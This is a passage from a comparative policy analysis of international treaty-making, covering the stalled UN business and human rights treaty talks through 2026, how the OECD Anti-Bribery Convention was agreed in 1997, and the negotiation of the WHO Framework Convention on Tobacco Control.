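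At the consultations of May 2026, states disagreed about how strong and broad the treaty should be. Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* names Palestine, Colombia and Mexico among those that wanted strong rights for victims and coverage of all business activities, while Japan, Saudi Arabia and Russia favoured a more restrictive text. *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026), by ESCR-Net, a network of groups that work on economic and social rights, adds that Brazil and Uruguay later sided with Palestine, Colombia and Mexico. It also quotes a campaigner who found the British contributions unhelpful too.

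Brazil moved from abstention in 2014 to support for a strong text. It has reason to care about access to courts in companies' home states. After a dam at an iron ore mine near Mariana collapsed in 2015, hundreds of thousands of Brazilians sued the Anglo-Australian mining company BHP in England, and the High Court found BHP liable in November 2025. But Brazil is also the home state of Vale, BHP's partner in that mine, so a strong treaty would also require Brazil to accept claims against its own companies.

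The old division between home and host states therefore explains less than it did in the 1970s. Russia and Saudi Arabia now join Japan in resisting strong language, and the EU's original demand on scope is closer to Colombia's position than to that of many African governments. A chair who narrowed the treaty to please African supporters would lose some Latin American ones and give the EU a reason to stay out. If he kept it broad, he would be accused of exceeding the mandate.

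### Due diligence laws and the European retreat

While the UN talks continued, several home states acted without a treaty. A French law of 2017 requires the largest companies to draw up and carry out plans to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, including harm by subsidiaries and regular suppliers. Germany passed a supply chain law in 2021, but victims cannot claim damages solely because a company broke it. In 2024 the EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. It applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and to foreign companies with the same turnover inside the EU. It would have required member states to let victims claim compensation when a company harmed them by intentionally or negligently failing to carry out its duties.

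These laws showed that governments could write due diligence into law, which answered one objection to the UN treaty. They also gave European companies a reason to want the same rules for foreign rivals, because a Chinese or American company with few sales in Europe had no such duties. A national law may still help victims less than its text suggests. Campaign groups used the French law to sue TotalEnergies, the largest shareholder in the Ugandan pipeline. In 2023 a Paris court rejected their case on procedural grounds without deciding whether the company had done enough.

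In February 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the directive's demands in order to make European companies more competitive, and in December 2025 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a much weaker version. It covers EU companies only if they have more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and it will not apply until July 2029. It also drops the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so each country's law again determines whether a victim can claim compensation.

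This last change probably matters more for the UN talks than the higher thresholds do. The treaty's liability article would give the farmer a claim against the parent, and European governments are unlikely to accept at the UN a rule they have just removed from their own law. Their concern for competitiveness could in theory lead them to favour a worldwide treaty, since it would bind rivals too. But they cannot count on the United States or China to join, and they could cut their own companies' duties at once.

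The EU has not left the negotiations again. According to CIDSE, a network of Catholic development agencies, it commented on nearly all the provisions discussed at the 2025 session, after the Commission had already proposed weakening the directive (CIDSE, 2025). This engagement may lead to a negotiating mandate. It may also be a way to ensure that any treaty requires no more than European law does.

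### The sessions of 2025 and 2026

In July 2024 the Human Rights Council agreed to pay for consultations between the annual sessions, which had been too short to work through a whole treaty. The UN Human Rights Council's *Chair Rapporteur proposed 2025 Roadmap and Methodology* (2024) listed five consultations and reserved two days in August for legal liability alone. Three took place, and ISHR reports that a lack of funds prevented a planned fourth. Delegates instead discussed liability at an earlier meeting, along with prevention, jurisdiction and applicable law.

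Sixty-three states attended the eleventh session, from 20 to 24 October 2025 (Sudhoff, 2025, *UN negotiations caught between corporate lobby and the struggle for global justice*). They worked through Articles 12 to 24, which cover matters such as legal assistance between states and the treaty's entry into force. A few days before the session, the chair had circulated 13 proposals for rewriting Articles 4 to 11, which contain most of the provisions that would matter to the farmer. ISHR complained that there was little time to review the proposals, and the chair gave governments until February 2026 to comment in writing.

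Some of the sharpest arguments were about subjects that had hardly come up in 2014. Colombia and Uruguay proposed that the text mention people of diverse sexual orientation and gender identity. The EU and some Latin American states agreed. Arab and some Asian states, including some not otherwise taking part in the negotiations, objected more strongly than in earlier years. Several governments also wanted the text to mention the right to a healthy environment. Each addition may improve protection for some victims, but it also gives more governments a reason to oppose the treaty.

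The session ended with unanimous approval of the chair's recommendations for further work. ESCR-Net's account of the session, *UN treaty on business and human rights*, says the chair wanted to finish the treaty within two years. *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, by NOVA BHRE, a research centre at a Lisbon law school, describes the next phase as a move "from political negotiation to technical consolidation".

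The 2026 consultations were still political. Delegates discussed Articles 12 to 24 on 7 and 8 April, and definitions, purpose and scope on 9 and 10 April. At the last meeting, on 28 and 29 May, they returned to definitions and discussed the preamble. The states attending, about 35 in all, again disagreed over whether the treaty should cover all businesses. Several opposed a reference to the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion that states have legal duties to act on climate change. Participants could attend only in person, which made it harder for people from affected communities to speak.

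The twelfth session took place in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026. According to Franciscans International, more than 60 states took part and completed a reading of the draft that had taken nearly four years. They discussed the chair's suggested wording for Articles 1 to 3 and for the later articles, but did not adopt a text.

Governments unanimously approved the chair's timetable for a new draft, three more consultations and another round of negotiations in October 2027, according to Rusca (2026) in *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales*, a report for a Chilean newspaper. The draft is due in February 2027, according to Franciscans International. It will be the first complete new text since July 2023, and the first that can show which competing proposals the chair thinks governments will accept.

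The idea of an international tribunal for companies also returned. The Global Campaign presented a policy paper on it, and Rusca reports that Cuba and Palestine spoke in favour. The campaign claims that other delegations showed interest. *Un tribunal pour les multinationales* (Huruy, 2026), an article in a Swiss newspaper, said the idea was gaining ground in Geneva. Governments have not agreed to create such a court or to negotiate one.

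Campaigners have a strong fairness argument, since foreign investors can use arbitration while the communities they harm usually have only national courts. A tribunal would also help where both the host state and the home state fail to act. But governments that hesitate to let their own courts hear claims against their companies are even less likely to let an international court hear them. Unless home states joined, the tribunal would also struggle to obtain documents from parent companies or collect damages. After twelve sessions, two governments support such a court, which is too little to overturn Ruggie's 2008 judgement that it was unrealistic.

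### Deadlock or progress

Supporters say the talks are close to a result. In May 2026, Franciscans International reported a general feeling that the process might end in 2027, and in October Friends of the Earth International saw "a strong Binding Treaty on the horizon". Supporters can point to the completed reading, the EU's fuller participation and a timetable that no government opposed. Wood (2025) noted that some states attended and spoke for the first time at the eleventh session.

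Attendance at the negotiations has fallen since 2018. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, counted almost 100 states at the fourth session that year, and Sudhoff's *Surprising advances* (2025) counted 74 in December 2024. CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) reported 63 and took their presence as a sign of growing global ownership. Attendance is a crude measure of support, since a delegation may come to obstruct and small countries may lack the money to send one.

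The unanimous votes are also weak evidence of progress. In 2025 and 2026 governments approved plans for further meetings, which commit none of them to a rule on liability or jurisdiction. A government that dislikes the treaty gives up almost nothing by agreeing to another consultation, and by continuing to take part it keeps the chance to weaken the text. Completing a reading does not mean that delegates have settled the articles they read. In May 2026 they were still arguing over which companies to cover, a question the footnote had raised in 2014.

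The negotiations are nevertheless not completely deadlocked, because the drafts have changed in substance. Negotiations on the Code of Conduct, by contrast, produced no further formal agreement after 1983. The treaty drafts have moved from direct duties on companies to duties on states, and from transnational business to all business. Both changes brought the treaty closer to the Guiding Principles and to what European governments had asked for. The EU now discusses the details, but after twelve years neither it nor the United States, Japan or China has promised to join.

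Campaigners fear that the chair will now win these governments over by weakening the text. CIDSE's *UN negotiations on business and human rights* argues that quality should come before any deadline, and four campaign networks warned in a joint statement in May against an instrument "shaped by political compromise". Their worry is reasonable, because a treaty that let each state decide when a parent company is liable would do little for the farmer. But delay also has drawbacks. Funding is already short, and European law has weakened during the talks, so a government that might have accepted a liability rule in 2024 may not accept one in 2027.

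Supporters could try to adopt a strong treaty by majority vote in the UN General Assembly, without the support of reluctant governments. The UN convention on migrant workers, which the Assembly adopted in 1990, suggests that those governments might then not join. It entered into force in 2003 and has about 60 parties, but none of the main Western destination countries for migrants is among them. A business treaty with only host states as parties would have the same weakness. It could improve those states' own laws and help them cooperate with each other, but a farmer with a claim against a parent company would still depend on the existing law of that company's home state.

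The rule on entry into force affects how likely the treaty is to take effect without the major home states. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Day 3* reports that campaign groups at the 2025 session asked for a threshold of 20 ratifications, which they described as normal practice. Host states could reach that number without any major home state. A condition like the bribery convention's export threshold would prevent this, but it would also let a few home states keep the treaty from ever taking effect.

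## How the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention was agreed

In 1989, while the UN Code of Conduct was failing, the United States asked the OECD to work on one kind of corporate misconduct, the bribery of foreign officials. The United States had already banned such bribes by its own companies and wanted their competitors to face the same rule. In 1997, 34 states signed a binding convention against foreign bribery. They included the United States, Japan and the large European countries, none of which has committed to the UN business and human rights treaty.

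### The American law of 1977

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act grew out of the Watergate scandal. Investigators looking into President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign found illegal corporate donations, then learned that companies also kept secret funds to pay foreign politicians. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, offered an amnesty to companies that disclosed such payments. More than 400 did so, according to *The OECD Convention on Bribery* (Pieth, Low and Bonucci, 2014), a legal commentary that opens with a history by Mark Pieth, who chaired the OECD talks. The payments they admitted totaled more than $300 million, according to *Easier Done Than Said* (Gutterman, 2012).

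The most damaging case was Lockheed, the largest US defence contractor, which had recently needed $250 million in government-backed loans to avoid bankruptcy. It had paid about $1 million to Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands and $1.7 million to Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka.

Members of Congress had several reasons to act. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017) emphasises national security. Senator Frank Church, who led hearings on the payments, feared that they would bring down friendly governments and support Soviet claims that capitalism was corrupt. SEC officials objected that companies were hiding the payments from their shareholders. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the bill, shared Church's worry but also called bribery "simply unethical". President Ford had proposed only that companies disclose the payments. Congress went further and made them a crime, and President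 Carter signed the Act in December 1977.

The Act bars American companies and foreign companies listed on US exchanges from giving anything of value to foreign officials, parties or candidates in order to win business. It also requires listed companies to keep accurate accounts, which makes secret funds harder to hide.

Other governments did not follow. Every OECD country banned the bribery of its own officials, but about half, including France, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, let companies deduct bribes to foreign officials from their taxable income. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, for example, a deductible bribe of $1 million cost a profitable company $600,000, and its home government lost the other $400,000 in tax revenue. Some embassies helped companies work out whom to pay.

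American companies said that the Act lost them contracts. In 1979 a White House task force estimated the lost trade at $1 billion a year. In a 1981 survey by Congress's auditors, more than 30 per cent of respondents that did business abroad said the bribery ban had caused American firms to lose foreign business. These were the opinions of companies that were lobbying against the Act, not measured losses.

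Companies could remove this disadvantage by having the Act weakened or by having their rivals bound too. Griffith and Lee, in *Toward an Interest Group Theory of Foreign Anti-Corruption Laws*, argue that companies preferred repeal or lax enforcement and saw binding their rivals as second best. Their behaviour fits this ranking, since the main business associations spent most of the 1980s trying to weaken the Act and campaigned hard for a treaty only after that had failed.

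### The failures of the 1970s

The US government began looking for an international agreement before the Act passed. In 1975 the Senate voted unanimously to seek anti-bribery rules in trade negotiations, and over the next few years American officials pushed for an agreement through the United Nations, the OECD and the trade talks.

They pushed hardest at ECOSOC, the UN council that had also set up the Commission on Transnational Corporations. The proposed agreement would have banned "illicit payments" to foreign officials. Cold War rivalry got in the way, and so did a dispute between developing and Western countries over whether to treat every payment to South Africa's apartheid government as illicit. Doing so would have come close to banning business with that government. The UN abandoned the effort in 1979.

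In 1976, OECD governments included a general principle against bribery in their declaration on multinational enterprises, which came with the voluntary guidelines that had helped reduce the pressure for the UN Code. They did not follow up on the principle, and Brewster finds that it changed no government's policy. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the main worldwide business association, drew up rules of conduct to complement the UN agreement. Pieth and colleagues describe these rules as more or less a dead letter once the UN talks failed.

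The trade talks took place under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Other governments refused to treat corruption as a trade issue. According to Brewster, when the United States later raised the subject at the WTO, other governments wanted better access to the American market in return. American negotiators would not grant it in exchange for a rule that they thought everyone should accept on principle. *Rule-Making in the WTO* (Abbott, 2001) also attributes much of the WTO's inaction on bribery to the political incentives of the major governments.

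At the UN, bribery got caught up in larger conflicts, and in the trade talks it became something to bargain with. The OECD avoided both problems because its members were mostly market economies competing for the same export contracts. But using the OECD was not enough on its own, because in the 1970s most members saw little reason to stop their companies from bribing foreign officials.

### From an instruction to a treaty

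In 1988 Congress amended the Act as part of a large trade bill. The amendment somewhat reduced companies' legal risk when they paid through agents, since prosecutors now had to show that a company knew about a bribe or had deliberately avoided finding out. But Congress kept the ban and told the president to negotiate an agreement at the OECD and report on progress. It also refused some lobbyists' request to let the president suspend the ban if the talks failed, so a treaty was now the companies' best hope of competing on equal terms.

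The OECD set up a working group in 1989, but its members, including the United States, sent junior officials. For several years the group had only cautious one-year mandates to compare national laws and study what might be feasible. Pieth and colleagues suspect that the administration of George H. W. Bush would have accepted a refusal from Japan and other competitors and used it as a reason to weaken the Act. The Clinton administration pushed much harder from 1993. Its secretary of state, Warren Christopher, had helped draft the Act under Carter.

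The first result was a Recommendation in May 1994. Governments promised to take "concrete and meaningful steps" against foreign bribery and listed areas to examine, including criminal law, tax and accounting. The Recommendation was not binding and let each government decide what to change, but the governments also agreed to review one another's progress regularly, which kept the subject on the agenda.

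A second Recommendation, in April 1996, asked governments to re-examine the tax deduction for bribes with a view to ending it. *The OECD Convention on Bribery* (Watson, 1998) reports that a year later only Norway and the Netherlands had passed laws to limit it, though several other countries were considering the matter. Also in 1996, the OECD's governing council agreed that members needed to make foreign bribery a crime.

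Governments then disagreed about the form of the commitment. The United States wanted another Recommendation, which countries could put into law quickly, while France and Germany wanted a treaty. The Basel Institute on Governance's *20 Years of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2017), which reports the recollections of people involved, says the French and German governments argued that only a treaty would hold every country to the same standards. This explanation is harder to accept in full because Germany proposed negotiating at the UN and France at the WTO, after earlier attempts at the UN and in trade talks had failed. Whatever their motives, moving the talks would probably have caused a long delay.

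In May 1997 governments reached a compromise that prevented this. They adopted a revised Recommendation with an agreed outline of the offence and promised to put bills before their parliaments by 1 April 1998. They also agreed to negotiate a treaty based on the same outline and open it for signature by the end of 1997. Even a government that stalled on the treaty would therefore have been politically committed to changing its law.

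Officials drafted the text over the summer, partly at a small meeting in Lugano, Switzerland, and completed it at two conferences by 21 November. All 29 OECD members signed on 17 December, along with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Chile and Slovakia. The drafting took about six months, but governments had worked out most of the content over the previous three years.

Japan, Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom ratified the convention between October and mid-December 1998. Canada's ratification on 17 December met the export threshold for entry into force, and the convention took effect on 15 February 1999. France, which had called for a binding treaty, did not ratify until July 2000.

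### Why European governments accepted it

The British, French and German governments at first resisted a ban on foreign bribery because they feared losing arms and infrastructure contracts. A French official told a World Bank official that French arms makers had to bribe because their American competitors received large subsidies from the Pentagon and the US export credit bank. Swedish diplomats similarly complained that the White House used its political power to make foreign governments buy American products. In their view, a ban would unfairly take away a European advantage and leave the American ones in place. Other officials treated bribery as normal in poorer countries. The British trade minister Lord Young said that companies had to pay kickbacks to do business in some places.

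Several changes weakened this resistance in the 1990s. Pieth and colleagues first point to the end of the Cold War. Western governments had tolerated corrupt politicians who seemed useful against Soviet influence, and some observers think Italian prosecutors could pursue their own country's political corruption only once the Soviet threat had gone. Scandals in Italy, Germany and France then made corruption an election issue. According to trade specialists Michael Gadbaw and Timothy Richards, cited by Brewster, France supported the 1994 Recommendation because its government could not risk looking soft on corruption at home.

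Expert opinion also changed. In the 1960s the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Joseph Nye had argued that bribery could sometimes help development, for instance by getting round a rigid bureaucracy. By the 1990s economists at the World Bank and elsewhere had gathered evidence that it did serious damage. The Bank had long treated corruption as a political matter outside its remit. In 1996 its new president, James Wolfensohn, called it a "cancer" and an economic problem, and the Bank later barred its contractors from paying bribes. The Bank's shift made it harder for governments to call foreign bribery harmless, but it came two years after the first OECD Recommendation, so it cannot have started the process.

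Transparency International is a campaign group that grew out of a dispute within the World Bank over corruption. Pieth and colleagues write that campaign groups gave the OECD talks no support in the early years, and that Transparency International took up the subject shortly after the 1994 Recommendation. It mattered much more in 1997, when it drafted a letter supporting action for the heads of large international companies to sign, and helped the lead American negotiator, Daniel Tarullo, win over reluctant governments.

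Business support also grew after some American companies changed their position. In 1992 General Electric paid $68.5 million in penalties over bribes linked to the sale of aircraft engines to Israel. Its chief executive, Jack Welch, decided the company would stop paying bribes, and it then wanted its competitors to stop too. Boeing and Merck took a similar view. General Electric was influential in the ICC, which tightened its own rules on bribery in 1996 and lobbied governments to accept the convention. The ICC now opposes binding rules in the UN human rights treaty, but on bribery some of its most powerful members were already bound and stood to gain if others were too.

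European governments also needed assurance that their rivals would act with them, as the earlier two-state example illustrates. The convention provided it through a common deadline and the export threshold. In Brewster's account, lobbying and the scandals persuaded governments to join but not necessarily to enforce the rules strictly. The British case supports this account. The United Kingdom ratified in 1998, taking the view that its existing bribery law was broad enough, and according to Pieth and colleagues its implementing legislation did not take effect until February 2002.

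### What the convention covers

Suppose a German turbine manufacturer pays an agent, who passes part of the money to a foreign energy minister in return for a contract. The convention obliges Germany to treat this as a crime, even if the minister's country has not joined the convention. Using an agent does not exempt the company, and offering the bribe is a crime whether or not the minister accepts it.

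A minister who takes a bribe also commits a wrong, but the convention does not require any country to punish him. It covers only the "supply side", the payment of bribes. Negotiators reasoned that companies are easier to deter than foreign officials, and that bribes would become scarce if all the main competitors refused to pay. This choice also made agreement easier. The UN Code had stalled largely over host governments' duties, whereas the OECD convention imposed no duties on host governments that did not join. Each party could carry out its duties through its own courts, without any host government's consent.

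Some payments fall outside the convention:

- **Bribes within one country, or between private companies.** The convention covers only payments to foreign public officials.
- **Payments to political parties and candidates.** The United States wanted to include them, as its own Act does. The official commentary on the text extends the convention only to people who hold public power in practice, such as party leaders in a one-party state.
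- **Payments to some managers of state-owned companies.** If a state company competes on normal commercial terms, without special subsidies or privileges, its managers do not count as public officials. Critics called this a large loophole because governments disagree about what a special subsidy is.
- **Small "facilitation payments".** These are fees to speed up routine services, such as issuing a permit. The American Act also exempts them.

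The parties agreed on "functional equivalence", meaning that each could use its own legal methods so long as they achieved the result the convention required. Japan, for instance, put the offence in its law on unfair competition instead of its criminal code. Other governments accepted this on condition that ordinary prosecutors and judges handled the cases.

A country could define bribery in its own words, but it could not require prosecutors to prove more than the convention's definition did. A law against paying officials to breach their duties could therefore comply if it assumed that every official has a duty to be impartial, but not if prosecutors had to prove what duties the official had under his own country's law.

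Watson describes American critics who thought that functional equivalence still treated companies unequally. A US company could face criminal prosecution, while a company from a country without corporate criminal liability would face only civil or administrative penalties. The convention also set no common level of punishment. It required only that penalties for individuals be comparable to those for bribing the country's own officials. Supporters replied that 34 different legal systems could not adopt one statute, and that a company pays a fine in either case. The second argument is persuasive if the fines are similar in size, but the convention did not guarantee that. The negotiators in effect left part of the dispute over equal treatment for later, when governments would examine one another's laws.

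### Peer review

Article 12 of the convention gives little detail on how peer review should work. The working group developed the procedure from the OECD's long practice of reviewing members' policies. In the first phase, it checked whether each country's new law met the convention's standards. In the second phase, which took close to seven years for the original parties, it examined whether countries were applying their laws.

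The government under review starts by answering a detailed questionnaire. Officials from other member countries lead the examination and draft a report with the OECD's staff. From the second phase onwards, they also visit the country and may interview up to a hundred people, including prosecutors, company managers and campaigners. The whole working group then questions the government and agrees on an evaluation, which the OECD publishes in full.

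OECD bodies normally decide by consensus, which would have let any government veto criticism of itself. At Pieth's suggestion, the group adopted a "consensus minus one" rule during the first phase. The country under review can argue its case and add a dissenting opinion to the report, but it cannot block the report. The Basel Institute on Governance considers this rule and compulsory publication the main reasons the convention works better than other anti-bribery treaties.

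The rule's weakness is that a country with one ally can still force changes to the report, so two governments with similar failings could protect each other. Pieth and colleagues think this unlikely because the countries compete for contracts and none wants to go easy on a rival. Their argument is plausible, though Pieth chaired the group and is not a neutral judge of it. The group was critical in its early reports. In the first phase, it found serious faults that needed immediate changes to the law in about a third of the countries it reviewed.

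The group also began tracking individual cases informally. Its staff compiled a list of bribery allegations from press reports and showed it to the members. Several governments volunteered corrections and additions, and others followed. The list, known as the Matrix, grew to several hundred pages and is now confidential.

This system avoided two problems the UN faced. In the Code talks, each side had wanted strong monitoring only of the other, whereas at the OECD every government reviewed others and was reviewed itself under the same rules. Ruggie's objection that no committee could supervise tens of thousands of companies did not apply, because the group reviewed a few dozen states and left the companies to national prosecutors.

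### Why the American law survived

If Congress had repealed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in the early 1980s, the United States would have had much less reason to seek a treaty. Researchers disagree about why Congress kept the law.

Gutterman attributes the Act's survival to a norm against corruption that was unusually strong in the United States after Watergate. She compares politicians to judges, who can depart from a precedent only if they can give acceptable reasons. Many politicians and companies wanted to weaken the Act, but few could say in public that American firms should be free to bribe. Senator John Chafee introduced a bill in 1981 to narrow companies' liability and end the SEC's role in enforcement, and he repeatedly had to explain that he did not support bribery. An executive who testified for the bill began by saying the same. The US trade representative, Bill Brock, also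 wanted changes and called the subject a political "hot potato".

Brewster accepts that moral feeling mattered but doubts it was enough. In her view, the Act survived because successive administrations brought few cases and settled them on lenient terms. This kept the cost to companies low and made repeal less urgent, but the remaining risk of prosecution gave companies a reason to want a treaty. Once the convention existed, other governments found it harder to object when American prosecutors pursued their companies, and they helped collect evidence. The United States could then enforce the Act strictly without putting its own firms at a disadvantage.

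In *Values and Interests*, Abbott and Snidal (2002) argue that neither values nor interests alone can explain how international law develops. They model how people and groups who act on values interact with those who act on interests, each with their own strategies.

The long campaign against the Act is hard to reconcile with Brewster's argument. If weak enforcement meant that the law cost companies little, the largest business associations had little reason to spend seven years trying to change it, although executives may still have worried about prison or a public scandal. The Senate's passage of Chafee's bill in November 1981 counts against Gutterman's argument, though less so because the Senate used a voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. The bill then stalled in the House of Representatives, where two Democratic committee leaders, Timothy Wirth and John Dingell, opposed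 it. They may have been acting on the norm, but the outcome also depended on their control of the committees.

The norm does not explain why administrations rarely enforced the Act. But Gutterman's argument is about what politicians could defend in public, and officials could leave the law unused without having to defend anything. The norm may have prevented repeal while weak enforcement made the law tolerable to business, in which case both explanations are partly right. The norm has since weakened. In 2025 President Trump openly paused enforcement in the name of competitiveness.

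Of the three accounts, only Brewster's tries to explain why enforcement increased around 1997. But the timing fits only roughly, because the SEC's head of enforcement was already predicting more cases in March 1997, two months before OECD governments agreed to negotiate a treaty. Officials may have expected an agreement, or the Clinton administration may have cared more about bribery. A 2002 law on corporate fraud also gave prosecutors new powers, so the convention was not the only cause of the later growth in cases.

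The debates of 1977 support Abbott and Snidal's view that motives were mixed. Church told his committee that its concern was foreign policy, not morality, while Proxmire appealed to both. Abbott and Snidal's approach also fits what happened abroad. In the 1970s the United States had moral and strategic reasons to act, but its competitors had little reason to join, and the talks failed. By 1994 American pressure and European scandals had led governments to make a non-binding promise. By 1997 campaigners, economists and some large companies were pressing for more, and governments agreed to a treaty.

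An explanation that allows for both values and interests is hard to prove wrong because it can fit almost any outcome. Pieth and colleagues also say that Abbott and Snidal misdescribe the period before the 1994 Recommendation, for which records are not easily available. Gutterman and Brewster mainly explain why the United States kept its law and wanted a treaty, which does not settle why its competitors agreed. Evidence about what European ministers feared and expected in 1997 would help most, but Pieth and colleagues chose not to discuss the behind-the-scenes negotiations.

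## How the tobacco control convention was agreed

Some of the largest American exporters wanted the bribery convention because it would bind their rivals, but cigarette companies had much less reason to want a tobacco treaty and began working against one before governments opened negotiations. The United States, Germany and Japan also resisted strong rules. Yet in May 2003 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) unanimously adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. It took effect on 27 February 2005 and had 183 parties by March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO FCTC Overview Guidelines 2026* (2026).

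### From proposal to negotiation

WHO's constitution lets its governing body, the World Health Assembly, adopt health treaties by a two-thirds vote, after which each member state decides whether to join. *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, an article published during the talks, notes that WHO had never used this power, although other UN bodies had long made treaties on related subjects.

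In 1995 the World Health Assembly asked for a study of whether a tobacco treaty was feasible, and in 1996 it called for one. Industry accounts cited in *Tobacco industry attempts to influence and use the German government* list Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as voting against the 1996 call. Work on the treaty gained momentum after July 1998, when Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, became WHO's director-general and made tobacco one of her priorities. In May 1999 the Assembly unanimously agreed to open negotiations.

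WHO chose a framework convention, a form governments had already used for environmental problems. Any later protocol would bind only the parties that joined it. *Non-communicable diseases and global health governance* describes the choice of a framework convention as strategic, made because governments worried about sovereignty and trade, the industry was applying pressure, and evidence about the harm from tobacco was still developing.

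Finance ministers had also worried that less smoking would reduce tax revenue and jobs. A 1999 World Bank report largely answered these concerns (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012, *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*). It found that tobacco control would benefit most national economies. People who stop buying cigarettes spend the money on other things, which supports jobs elsewhere. The Bank also estimated that a 10 per cent price rise cuts smoking by about 4 per cent in rich countries and 8 per cent in poorer ones. If a poorer country sells 100 packs at $2 each, half of it tax, and raises the tax by 20 cents a pack, sales fall to 92 packs but tax revenue rises from $100 to $110.40. The argument was weaker for the few countries, such as Malawi, that depended heavily on exporting tobacco leaf.

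By 2000, lawsuits in the United States had forced cigarette companies to publish millions of pages of internal papers. That year a committee of experts appointed by Brundtland drew on these papers to report that companies had spent years trying to undermine WHO's work on tobacco. The report made it easier for WHO to keep the companies out of the negotiations. The companies could still argue their case at public hearings that October, which drew more than 500 written submissions and 144 speakers.

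A working group first prepared a draft at two meetings. Governments then negotiated over six rounds from October 2000 to 1 March 2003, under two successive chairs from Brazil, a major tobacco exporter.

### Supporters and opponents

African governments, many of which negotiated as a bloc, pressed for a strong text, as did India, Thailand and other members of WHO's South-East Asia region. Cigarette companies were expanding in poorer countries as sales fell in richer ones, and most of the poorer countries had no large cigarette exporter to protect.

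The supporters also had less to lose by acting alone than governments considering a ban on foreign bribery. In the earlier two-state example, a government that restrained its firms lost business to the other state's firms. A country that bans cigarette advertising loses little if its neighbours do not, and fewer of its people smoke whatever other governments decide. Governments did need some help from each other, because smuggled cigarettes and foreign advertising cross borders. But most of the measures were worth taking alone, and a treaty could give a health minister support against the companies and against colleagues in other ministries.

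Researchers usually name the United States, Germany and Japan as the main opponents of a strong treaty, and some add China. Philip Morris, the largest listed cigarette company, was American. The Japanese government owned most of Japan Tobacco, and China had a state tobacco monopoly. Germany's stake was less obvious. Grüning and colleagues attribute its resistance partly to decades of industry influence over its science and policy. They also cite the country's Nazi past, its reliance on industry self-regulation and its isolation from English-speaking research.

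The American delegation was under pressure at home. According to Washingtonian magazine, staff of Senator Jesse Helms, from the tobacco state of North Carolina, summoned the US official Thomas Novotny four times in the later Clinton years. Philip Morris gave the Republican Party $57,767 a week before the second round of talks. The timing is suggestive, but large companies donate for many reasons, and the donation does not show that Philip Morris changed the American position.

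When the sixth round of negotiations ended, the United States and Germany were the notable exceptions to the agreement, according to the Canadian Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Both still joined in adopting the convention unanimously on 21 May 2003. Germany ratified it in December 2004. The United States signed it in May 2004 but has never ratified it, so it has no duty to carry out the convention's measures. Ratification would require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

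### The advertising ban

Supporters wanted every country to ban tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship. Opponents replied that their constitutions protected advertising as free speech. The objection had a basis in the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down some of Massachusetts's limits on tobacco advertising in 2001, during the negotiations.

The constitutional case against a total ban on tobacco advertising was weaker in many countries than the ban's opponents claimed. British American Tobacco had planned a review of national constitutions to show how difficult a ban would be. The International Advertising Association, an ally of the company, then told WHO's hearings that all 50 constitutions in a study guaranteed freedom of expression. Grüning and colleagues found a copy of the study, which reported that only Sweden's constitution protected commercial speech. Germany's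 advertising federation called a total ban unconstitutional, and German delegates took the same position. Germany's constitutional court had not ruled on the question, but it had strongly indicated that a ban might be lawful.

Article 13 of the treaty text that WHO (2003) submitted to the Assembly settles the dispute over tobacco advertising with a rule and an exception. Each party must introduce a comprehensive ban within five years, "in accordance with its constitution or constitutional principles". A party whose constitution prevents this must instead restrict advertising, ban misleading advertising, require health warnings on the rest and make companies report their advertising spending to the authorities. These duties keep the exception from becoming a complete exemption, but the article does not specify how strict the restrictions must be.

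The article also appoints no outside body to decide whether a constitution really prevents a ban, so a government can largely decide this for itself. Another party could object, but under Article 27 it would first have to negotiate, and it could take the dispute to binding arbitration only if both sides had accepted arbitration in advance.

Negotiators treated cross-border advertising similarly. The ban covers advertising sent abroad from a party's territory, subject to that party's "legal environment and technical means". A party that bans a form of advertising at home may also ban it when it comes from abroad. This helps with imports such as magazines, but much less with foreign broadcasts that the receiving country cannot easily block.

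Germany accepted the convention only once the exception was in the text. This is the clearest evidence that flexible wording changed a government's position.

### Trade law

Governments feared that a rule on cigarettes might breach their WTO obligations. In 1990, after an American complaint, a trade panel had ruled that Thailand could not keep out foreign cigarettes while selling its own, but could limit smoking through measures that treated both alike, such as an advertising ban.

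Many supporters wanted the convention to put health above trade where the two conflicted. Cigarette companies commissioned several legal analyses to support claims that the proposed measures would violate trade law. Weishaar and colleagues could not judge most of these analyses because the companies withheld them as confidential legal advice. WHO and the WTO jointly concluded in 2002 that none of the proposals was "inherently WTO-inconsistent". Disputes could still arise over how a particular country wrote or applied its law.

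Russia and Turkey opposed giving the convention priority over trade agreements. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American group, complained that the chair's draft had dropped the idea despite widespread support in earlier rounds. The draft also left out a commitment not to promote tobacco exports.

The final text contains no rule for conflicts with trade agreements. Its preamble says the parties are "determined to give priority to their right to protect public health", but a preamble mainly guides how courts and governments interpret a treaty. Article 2 allows parties to make other agreements on tobacco if these are compatible with the convention, and does not mention existing trade treaties. *International Trade Versus Public Health During the FCTC Negotiations, 1999-2003* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2011) attributes the missing rule to a political compromise.

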